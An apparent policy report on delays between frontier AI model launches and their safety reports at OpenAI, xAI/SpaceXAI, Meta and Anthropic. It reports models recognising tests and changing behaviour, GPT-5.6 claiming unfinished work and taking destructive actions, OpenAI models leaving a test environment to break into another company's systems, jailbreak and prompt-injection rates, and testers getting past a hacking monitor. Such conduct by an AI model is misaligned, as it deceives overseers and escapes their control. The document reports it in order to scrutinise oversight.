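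### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On May 14, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini for all users. The same day it launched the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test scores for its models.

Developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 for 30 days when VentureBeat reported its safety scores. The model scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe answers to standard requests for prohibited content and 0.86 on harder ones. It was also tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It scored 0.96 against jailbreaks collected from human testers but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test on which OpenAI scores a model against the most effective tenth of attacks for each prompt. GPT-4o mini and o3 did better on StrongReject.

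A page like this has advantages over a launch report, because a developer can update it when a model changes or a test improves, and readers can compare several models in one place. Wiggers (2025) reports in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that OpenAI said it would update the hub with "major model updates".

But the hub was a poor substitute for a system card, and OpenAI did not present it as one. It called the scores a "snapshot" and advised readers to consider them alongside its system cards and its assessments of dangerous capabilities, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. The hub covered only four kinds of test, all in text: prohibited content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model follows the right instructions when they conflict. It had no results on biological weapons or cyberattacks, the subjects of the most important findings in the deep research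 card.

OpenAI also promised to update the hub only "periodically", so entries have no due date and no one can call them late. If new scores replace old ones, readers may be unable to find out what the developer had disclosed when they started using a model. A developer could fix these problems by adding each model to its hub by the release date, including the dangerous-capability results and keeping dated copies of old entries, which would amount to publishing a safety report at launch in a different format.

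### Deadlines and exemptions

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that because the commitments were voluntary, each company could decide "whether or when to release a system card". A deadline settles only the timing, so if OpenAI had promised in April 2025 to publish a card for every frontier model on release day, it could have kept that promise and still published nothing about GPT-4.1. Its actual promises left the same gap, because in February it had described publishing cards for "new frontier AI systems", and the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier.

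A strict deadline can make an exemption more tempting. If a report must be ready on launch day, a developer with a borderline model can delay the launch or decide that the model doesn't need a report.

One solution is a threshold the developer can't reinterpret, such as the amount of computing power used in training, which California's law uses. Even then, a company can dispute what the law requires of a model, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

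Some exemptions are still reasonable, because developers release many minor versions and few people would read a long report on each. But a developer that claims an exemption could publish its reasons on launch day, naming the earlier model it relies on and the tests that justify the comparison. For GPT-4.1, this would have taken a page or less. Critics could then have challenged the comparison with o3 in April, a month before Heidecke explained it.

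## xAI's Grok models: from no report to a report days later

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a safety report and published one 42 days later. By the following summer, it was publishing reports sooner. Its report on Grok 4.5 came out six days after the first users got the model, and its report on Grok 4.6 is dated the day of the launch. The company revised both reports within a week.

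### Grok 4 and its critics

Grok 4 was xAI's flagship, so the company could not plausibly have called it experimental, as Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro, or argued that it was not a frontier model, as OpenAI had for GPT-4.1. Eight days after the launch, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed or would be published. The company had not disclosed safety tests for earlier Grok models either.

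xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. Those set no deadline for the missing report, but xAI did miss their February 2025 deadline for a safety framework, when it had only a draft. The company said it would release an updated version within three months, and took six.

The sharpest criticism came from researchers at rival companies. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, objected that xAI had published no system card or information about dangerous-capability tests. He called the company's conduct "completely irresponsible" and said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". Days earlier, an older version of Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI had apologized.

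Barak and Marks both worked for xAI's competitors. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment for that reason, but that "it's not about competition". His employer had faced similar criticism over deep research and GPT-4.1 that spring. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had "issues" too, but said they at least assessed their models before release and documented the findings, whereas xAI did not.

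The critics' jobs are a reason to discount their strong wording, but anyone could check that there was no card. Marks also implied that xAI had done no testing, which he couldn't have known from outside. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that this was false and that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. He gave no results, so his reply did not answer the charge that xAI had not reported its tests. Marks had also asked which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards, which nobody outside the company could answer in July.

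One of Marks's examples gives weaker support for early reports. Users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this and explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked up what Musk or the company had said. The company changed the model's instructions and published the changes. A launch-day card would have warned users about this behavior only if xAI had already found it, and the company's account suggests it noticed the problem after release.

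### The first card and framework

On August 20, 2025, xAI published its first model card, for Grok 4, along with a finished framework. In the framework, xAI (2025) divided risks into malicious use and loss of control and set a numerical limit for each. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to.

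xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes some of Grok 4's results for comparison. Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time on MASK, just under the limit. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 55 percent, compared with a human baseline of 22 percent. xAI relied on safeguards, including filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, rather than arguing that Grok 4 was too weak in biology to be dangerous.

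That makes the six-week delay more serious, because outsiders had doubted in July that the safeguards existed. Besides Barak's complaint, Al-Sibai cites an anonymous tester who found "no meaningful safety guardrails" in the model. In the August card, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of harmful queries in the company's own test, even when users tried to get around its refusals. xAI may have strengthened the safeguards in the meantime, so that the card described a safer model than the one people had been using, or its test may have missed the kinds of request that outsiders were making. If xAI had published the card on launch day, critics could have compared the company's figures with how the same model responded to them.

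The first version of the card credited the UK AI Security Institute with some of the outside testing. xAI removed the institute's name within two days but left the card's date unchanged, so readers could not rely on the date to tell when the card was last edited.

A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a cheaper coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Its model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK, well over the framework's limit of 50 percent. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but the framework contained no such exception. Outsiders could point out the breach only because xAI had published the number.

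### Grok 4.20: already in use

xAI replaced its framework at the end of December. In the new version, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's new AI law. The company dated its card for Grok 4.20 April 7, 2026, and wrote in it that the model was already "publicly available through our consumer web and mobile apps". Users therefore came before the report again. The card does not give the date when they got access, so a reader can't work out the lag from it. A developer could fix this by printing the release date next to the publication date.

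In xAI's tests, Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in chat. It did worse as an agent, complying with 30 percent of explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, and hidden instructions hijacked it in 33 percent of attempts. xAI also found that the model had become better at following system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, including prompts that encouraged misuse. Given such prompts, it cooperated in 32 percent of the audit's scenarios, up from 20 percent for Grok 4.1.

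That last finding is most useful to developers, because they write their own system prompts, while xAI writes the ones in its consumer apps. The card mentions only the consumer apps as places where the model was then available. If developers got access later, they had the warning in time, even though the report was late for app users.

### Grok 4.5: a card after six days

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the company took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its first model under that name was Grok 4.5, which it trained with the coding tool Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on July 8. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reports that Cursor users got the model that day and the wider public got it on July 9. Cursor offered it on every plan, so July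 8 counts as the first day of public availability. The card is dated July 14, so the reporting lag is six days, which may also matter under California law.

Park criticized the company for launching with no card and no safety results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also became generally available on July 9, with a system card that described the model claiming to have done work it had not and taking destructive actions. For most of a week, developers choosing between the two could read about GPT-5.6's faults but not Grok 4.5's. This can benefit the less open company, because a careless reader may assume the model with no documented faults is safer.

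SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) filled part of this gap by reporting the company's own test of whether an agent truthfully describes the work it has done. Grok 4.5 scored 84 percent, compared with 65 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

SpaceXAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities, so that readers would know where it was most useful. Safety takes up about 8 of the 22 pages, after long sections on coding, office work and research. The company had become faster at publishing reports, but it had also dropped some of the tests that bear on loss of control. Unlike the Grok 4.20 card, this one has no audit of whether the model would sabotage its operators or could tell when it was being tested.

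On cybersecurity, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 was strong at reproducing known software vulnerabilities without safeguards. With safeguards, it complied with 7.8 percent of the risky requests in the company's own test. On biology, the company described the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" but didn't state the threshold in the card. It expected the model to give only limited help to someone who already had training. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent on the virology test, compared with 54 percent for Grok 4.20 three months earlier.

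SpaceXAI revised the card on July 20. The most striking change was to CyberGym, the test of reproducing vulnerabilities. The table gives the percentage scores from both versions.

| Model | July 14 card | July 20 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 73.1 |

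Opus 4.8 scored zero in the first version because it refused the tasks, as a footnote explained. But the test is meant to measure ability, and the revised version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) instead uses figures from the rivals' own system cards, measured without safeguards where possible. Grok 4.5 fell from first place to third. Anyone who skimmed the first version would have thought that Grok 4.5 was the most capable hacking model in the comparison and that Opus 4.8 had no hacking ability.

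SpaceXAI also changed its description of how it tested the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry. It first wrote that it had run the tests with safeguards on, then wrote in the revision that it had run them without safeguards, yet the scores are identical. The change affects how to read the results, because a high score with safeguards on would mean that ordinary users could get those answers.

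The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It changed Grok 4.5's score on a web-research test from 85.3 to 38.4 percent, and the new figures for both models listed are the same as those for an unrelated database test. SpaceXAI gave 85.3 percent again in its next card.

As with Google's April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corrections are some reason to take more time. But Grok 4.5's own safety scores were the same in both versions, and the revised card's six extra pages mostly cover coding and engineering benchmarks.

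### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12. The next day, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) described it as the second release in a row without a model card. This was wrong about the previous release, Grok 4.5, whose model card had come out a month earlier.

The claim about Grok 4.6 is harder to judge. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, with a revision on August 17. SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), has a section on safety testing but does not mention a card, so Forkast may have missed the card. Or SpaceXAI may have posted the card a few days after launch and given it the launch date. If the revision date is right, the card came out between zero and five days after the launch.

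SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated on August 12, describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, meaning that the company had trained the existing model further. This made SpaceXAI's job easier this time, because it could rerun many of the tests from the July card. The company also gave an unrestricted version of the model to unnamed outside evaluators and wrote that they had confirmed its cybersecurity findings.

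The new card has a list of changes, which the revised Grok 4.5 card lacked. According to the list, SpaceXAI corrected its results on hacking requests, self-harm, honesty and one other benchmark. The list doesn't include the old figures, so readers can't tell from it whether the model was safer or less safe than the company first reported. In the corrected version, Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than Grok 4.5 on self-harm (it failed in 0.84 percent of cases, up from 0.50) and on honesty under pressure (1.90 percent, up from 0.67), but it refused requests about biological and chemical weapons more reliably than Grok 4.5.

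Grok 4.7, which came out on September 21, is a bigger change. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new and larger base model and "an entirely new safeguard stack", so the results for Grok 4.6 are a poor guide to it. The post gives two safety results: Grok 4.7 scored 62.4 percent on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark, the top score, and let through 3.3 percent of risky requests on SpaceXAI's own hacking test. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) repeats the claim that both were records. The hacking figure may not be comparable with the 6.9 percent for Grok 4.6, because SpaceXAI had moved to a new version of the test.

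The post doesn't mention a model card, and it is unclear whether SpaceXAI has published one. It should have, because the company states on xAI's *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models, though it doesn't promise them by any particular date.

| Model | First public availability | Date on card | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
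| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | 0 to 5 days |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Cutting the lag from six weeks to less than one was an improvement, particularly because the company now replaces its models so quickly. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after that. At this pace, a card as late as Grok 4's would come out after a newer model had replaced the one it described. Even six days was about a sixth of Grok 4.5's time as the company's newest model, and Cursor encouraged people to try Grok 4.5 straight away by doubling their usage allowance for the first week.

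A slower rollout could give the company time to publish first. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 for developers but not in its consumer apps, so people who waited for it in the apps could have read the card before using the model. Musk announced on November 10 that the next model, Grok 4.8, would also start with a limited rollout, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). In late November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) reported that Grok 4.8 was still in beta testing and had no release date.

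## Meta's Muse Spark: a full report 20 days after launch

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, along with a new safety framework and a short summary of its safety tests. The full safety report, more than 150 pages long, is dated April 28. The summary gave readers more information than they would get three months later, when SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 with no safety results. But the summary left out Meta's finding that, without safeguards, Muse Spark probably posed a high risk of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons.

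### What Meta published on launch day

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta created in 2025. On launch day, anyone could use it in the Meta AI assistant, on the web or in an app, and Meta offered selected partners a private preview through an API. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's smart glasses would get the model in the coming weeks. Meta had let people download its earlier Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark on its own systems.

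Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), is mostly about the model's abilities and has three paragraphs on safety. Meta wrote that it had tested the model before and after adding safeguards, and that the model strongly refused requests about biological and chemical weapons. It also wrote that, in cybersecurity and loss of control, the model lacked the autonomous ability or hazardous tendencies needed to carry out the threats in Meta's framework. Overall, Meta judged the model to be "within safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured", given how the model was being deployed.

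Meta also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognized that it was being tested. Meta followed up and found early signs that this awareness might change the model's behavior in a small number of tests, but decided that this was no reason to hold back the release.

A second post, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), announced the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a stricter version of the company's earlier safety framework with a new section on loss of control. It also introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, in which Meta would give its test results, its reasons for deploying a model and the limitations it was still working on.

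Both posts now refer to the Muse Spark report as if it already existed, and the launch post says that full results "are available" in it. Meta probably edited both posts after April 28. AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a summary of the second post on a market-news site, reports Meta as saying that it "will issue" the report. The summary alone is weak evidence of an edit, but it fits the date on the report. The main safety claims were certainly public by launch day, because Kahn's article from that day repeats several of them.

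The reporting lag is 20 days if only the full report counts as a safety report, and zero if the launch post counts too. There is some reason to count the post, because Meta gave a conclusion in it for each area of dangerous capability, which Google had not done in its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta gave readers very little evidence in the post to check those conclusions.

### What readers learned on April 28

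The table compares the launch-day posts with Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on the three most important points.

| Subject | April 8 posts | April 28 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Not stated | Likely "high risk" |
| Risk after safeguards | "Safe margins" | "Moderate or lower" in all three areas, with the supporting tests |
| Whether recognizing a test changed the model's behavior | Early signs in "a small subset" of tests | Evidence of an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations |

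Under Meta's framework, a model is "high risk" if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome. Meta could not rule this out for Muse Spark without safeguards. It released the model because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The safeguards included refusals, systems to detect people who repeatedly tried to misuse the model, and monitoring of suspicious behavior over longer periods.

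A careful reader could have suspected this on April 8. Meta had said that the model wasn't capable or inclined enough to be dangerous in cybersecurity or loss of control, but for biology and chemistry it had said only that the model refused. The difference was easy to miss. Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* described the refusals on biological and chemical threats and then reported that the model lacked the capabilities required "to realize such scenarios". Meta had made that claim only about cybersecurity and loss of control, and its finding on biology and chemistry was close to the opposite.

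Biosecurity researchers and independent testers could have made the most use of the finding during the 20 days. If Muse Spark's safety depends on its safeguards, outsiders have a strong reason to test them early, while Meta is still adding the model to more apps. Government officials could have used the finding too, unless Meta had told them privately. Kahn reported that Meta hoped to release the weights of later models. The finding also bears on whether it should, because people who download a model can remove many of its safeguards.

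Most users of Meta AI could have done little with the information. Muse Spark was also not unusually knowledgeable about biology. On a virology troubleshooting test, it scored 49.7 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4 (49.5) and slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9). It was better than either at refusing dangerous biology requests. The delay probably did not put the public in much more danger, but it kept outsiders from knowing how much depended on Meta's safeguards.

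Meta's judgment after safeguards, "moderate or lower", is a more formal version of its earlier phrase "safe margins" and told readers little by itself. The evidence behind it was more useful. Critics and regulators could read the rules in Meta's framework from April 8, but they could not check whether the company had followed them until it published the results.

The results also included weaknesses that Meta had not described at launch. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6 percent of cases, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On one test, prompt injections, or hidden instructions, succeeded 11.7 percent of the time against Muse Spark and 0.2 to 3 percent of the time against the three rival models Meta tested.

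Meta presented the results on hidden instructions as a baseline for future products, because Meta AI did not yet let users connect outside tools that an attacker could exploit. The results mattered more to partners in the private preview, who might have wanted to build the model into software that reads email or web pages. Meta may have warned those partners directly. If it didn't, they had to find the weakness themselves or wait for the full report on April 28.

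The summary had already given the main finding about the model's behavior during tests. The full report added that 3 of 20 evaluations were affected and gave a possible explanation. These were mostly external evaluations with public materials, so the model may have been more likely to recognize them. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch.

With that detail, researchers who tested Muse Spark on public benchmarks in April would have known which of their results to trust less. Meta also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone cannot rule this out.

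Outside testers provided some of the missing information before the full report came out. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), published on April 16, explains that Meta had used PropensityBench, a test whose development the university led, to see how the model behaved under simulated operational pressure. By the next day, Help Net Security had updated its article with a finding from Irregular, a security testing firm, that Muse Spark could handle individual attack techniques but could not chain them into a full operation.

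These accounts came from organizations that had worked on the tests, and Irregular's account supported what Meta had said about cybersecurity. Neither could replace the missing "high risk" finding. PropensityBench covers biology and chemistry, but it measures whether a model is inclined to use dangerous capabilities, not how capable it is. Apollo Research dates its own entry on Muse Spark May 26, so for the first 48 days readers may have had only Meta's account of Apollo's findings.

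### Contemplating mode

On April 8, Meta announced Contemplating mode, a stronger version of Muse Spark in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. Meta reported that the mode scored 58 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and said it would roll out gradually on the Meta AI website. The April 28 report covers Muse Spark in its ordinary "Thinking" configuration, so it does not show whether Contemplating mode is safe.

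The mode got its own report, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated June 3, 56 days after Meta advertised the mode's scores. The gap between release and report may be shorter, because it is unclear when the public first got access. Meta wrote in the June report, "We therefore release Muse Spark Contemplating within Meta AI", which suggests a release around that date, but in April it had described the mode as something it was already releasing. If some users had the mode in April, its safety report came weeks after release.

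Meta again rated the unprotected model high risk in chemistry and biology but concluded that the existing safeguards were adequate. The extra reasoning raised the score on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens from 55.7 to 60.9 percent, while the refusal rate on a set of biology requests fell from 98.0 to 95.4 percent. Meta ran only a subset of its earlier tests and did not repeat the hacking tests, partly because users could reach the mode only through a chat window that lacked the tools needed for such attacks.

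Relying on earlier work in this way is a reasonable way to keep reports manageable when a developer adds a mode to an existing model, but it works only once the original report is out. Before April 28, Meta could not have pointed readers to the evidence the shorter report depends on.

Meta was clearer about a later mode. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), dated September 2, announced that the model was available with its existing reasoning modes and that "max reasoning" would follow once Meta had finished additional safety testing.

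### Muse Spark 1.1 and later releases

Muse Spark 1.1 came out on July 9 (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has the same date and runs to more than 110 pages. The new model replaced the original Muse Spark in Meta AI after 92 days, and the original had no full report for more than a fifth of that time.

The new model was also riskier in some ways. Outside developers could now use it through an API and connect it to tools, and its success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 percent. Meta could no longer rule out that, without safeguards, the model was high risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. It stated both findings on the first page of the report, along with its judgment that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

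Publishing on release day was especially useful to developers. Meta advised them to add their own safeguards, limit the model to approved tools and isolate the workspace it runs in. That advice is far easier to follow before building a product than after customers have started using it.

The record for Meta's autumn releases is less complete. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), published on September 8, explained how the Muse agent worked so that people could judge how far to trust it. It is unclear whether Meta published a safety report when it introduced Muse Wonder, a more capable model, in October. Its April framework suggests that it should have, since the company said the new standards would apply to all its frontier deployments and that the reports would show how it was meeting them.

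### Whether the full report needed 20 more days

There is a good case for giving Meta some time. The April report was the company's first under a new framework, and it compares Muse Spark with three rival models on dozens of tests. Google and SpaceXAI had to revise figures in cards they published sooner. The wait also seems to have helped Meta's work on evaluation awareness, because the company had only "initial evidence" on April 8 but could give a count by April 28.

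The same defense doesn't apply to the "high risk" finding. Meta's framework allows it to deploy a high-risk model only after implementing and validating safeguards, so the company must have known about the finding before launch. Meta also described the report as a record of its "pre-deployment evaluation process" and the evidence behind its launch decision. It could have stated the finding in one sentence on April 8, just as accurately as it did 20 days later.

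Extra time did not make every figure final either. In April, Meta reported a failure rate of 44.6 percent for the original Muse Spark on its main jailbreak test. In July, it gave the rate as 25.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell, from 81.7 to 51.0 percent, so Meta had probably changed the test rather than found a mistake. A developer that held its report until its methods stopped changing could release several more models before publishing it.

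Meta finished a long report by release day for Muse Spark 1.1, although it had the April report to build on. A 20-day delay is therefore easier to excuse for a first report than for later ones. Even the first time, Meta could have finished the report before putting the model in the assistant. It was already planning to add Muse Spark to its largest apps in stages.

Publishing a summary on launch day and a full report later can still be sensible. Few people will read 150 pages that day, and California's law also requires summaries of risk assessments. But the summary should include the worst test results, a date for the full report and any dangerous capability that only the safeguards prevent people from using. If Meta had disclosed such a capability in its summary, Kahn could have told Fortune's readers on April 8 why it mattered that Muse Spark refused 98 percent of the requests on a bioweapons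 test.

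## Reports published at or before release: GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026 and published its system card the same day. By February 10, a watchdog group had compared the card with OpenAI's safety framework and accused the company of breaking its own rules. Critics could use the card to make specific objections, but people were already using the model by then.

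Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, when only selected partners could use the model. Anthropic released a different but comparable model to everyone 63 days later, so the public had time to prepare.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one test, which simulates network attacks, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could not rule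 out that the model was High, so it applied safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

The card also described weaknesses in the safeguards. In one exercise, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for ways around the automated monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and found six that worked on every test prompt. The UK AI Security Institute found another way past the safeguards in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these findings did not justify stopping the launch, partly because it had other safeguards in place.

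The testers in the longer exercise had used earlier models between December and January. OpenAI thought newer versions could change some of the results, but probably not by much.

### The Midas Project's allegation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table of dangerous capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. It requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

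The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without putting these safeguards in place. Since January, California law has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own commitment.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had already made this argument in a note in the card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify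 it.

The framework's cybersecurity entry mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards does not include it as a condition. OpenAI's explanation of why the safeguard exists is plausible, but its critics' reading of the requirement is more natural. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

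A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any area. Readers could take this to cover every High model or only those with long-range autonomy, and only the narrower reading would help OpenAI.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes. The other evidence was mixed:

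- OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- Irregular, the security firm that later tested Muse Spark, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in its test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* also reports that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages.

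OpenAI also applied a more cautious standard to cybersecurity than to long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious standard to both, it would have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading.

The critics relied on the card itself for the rating, the note about ambiguous wording and the admission about testing. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI released Grok 4, critics could complain only that there was no report. Because OpenAI published its report promptly, critics could make a more specific accusation, which gives a less scrupulous company a reason to publish late or say less.

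### Why the objection could not affect the release

The Midas Project needed at most five days to make its case. If OpenAI had published the card a week before the launch, the objection could have arrived in time for the company to answer it, add safeguards or postpone the release. But nobody could have forced OpenAI to do any of this. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later account from the Midas Project's side, points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model is released.

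Even a week's notice might have been too late for the disputed safeguards, because they concern use inside OpenAI, where staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex before its public release. OpenAI cited its monitoring of that use as evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But it conceded that the monitoring ran after the fact and could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a formal safeguards report.

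The objection could still have influenced later stages of the rollout. In the card, OpenAI said it had yet to offer the model to developers through its API.

### What has happened since February

It is unclear whether California has acted on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under California law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but OpenAI (2026) describes it as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This may make a similar complaint harder to bring, because breaking a promise found only in a voluntary policy might not break the law.

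The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Both models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about that model in February. But it makes the company's lack of a good test for autonomy look more serious.

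In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced wider monitoring of the company's most capable models during training and testing, with a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It attributed the changes mainly to the Hugging Face incident and to signs that its next model, Astra, might be more dangerous. The February card had disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring about five months before the incident, but OpenAI announced these changes only after it.

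### Mythos Preview: a card before general release

Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, which were allowed to use it only for cybersecurity. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the participants. Willison explained on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), that Anthropic believed the software industry needed time to prepare for models this good at finding security flaws.

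Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Anthropic said it was important to document the model and learn about it while developing the next generation of models and their safeguards. It also said its safety policy had not required it to restrict access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by May 22. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. But the partners found these flaws by using the model, and could have done so even if Anthropic had never published a system card.

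Most other organizations had no access. Anthropic later estimated in an update on the program that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind. In the meantime, they could act on the card's warning by installing security updates faster, tightening default settings and checking their own code with weaker models. Customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It is hard to know how much of this work the card prompted, because Anthropic announced Project Glasswing at the same time and published a technical post about the model's hacking abilities.

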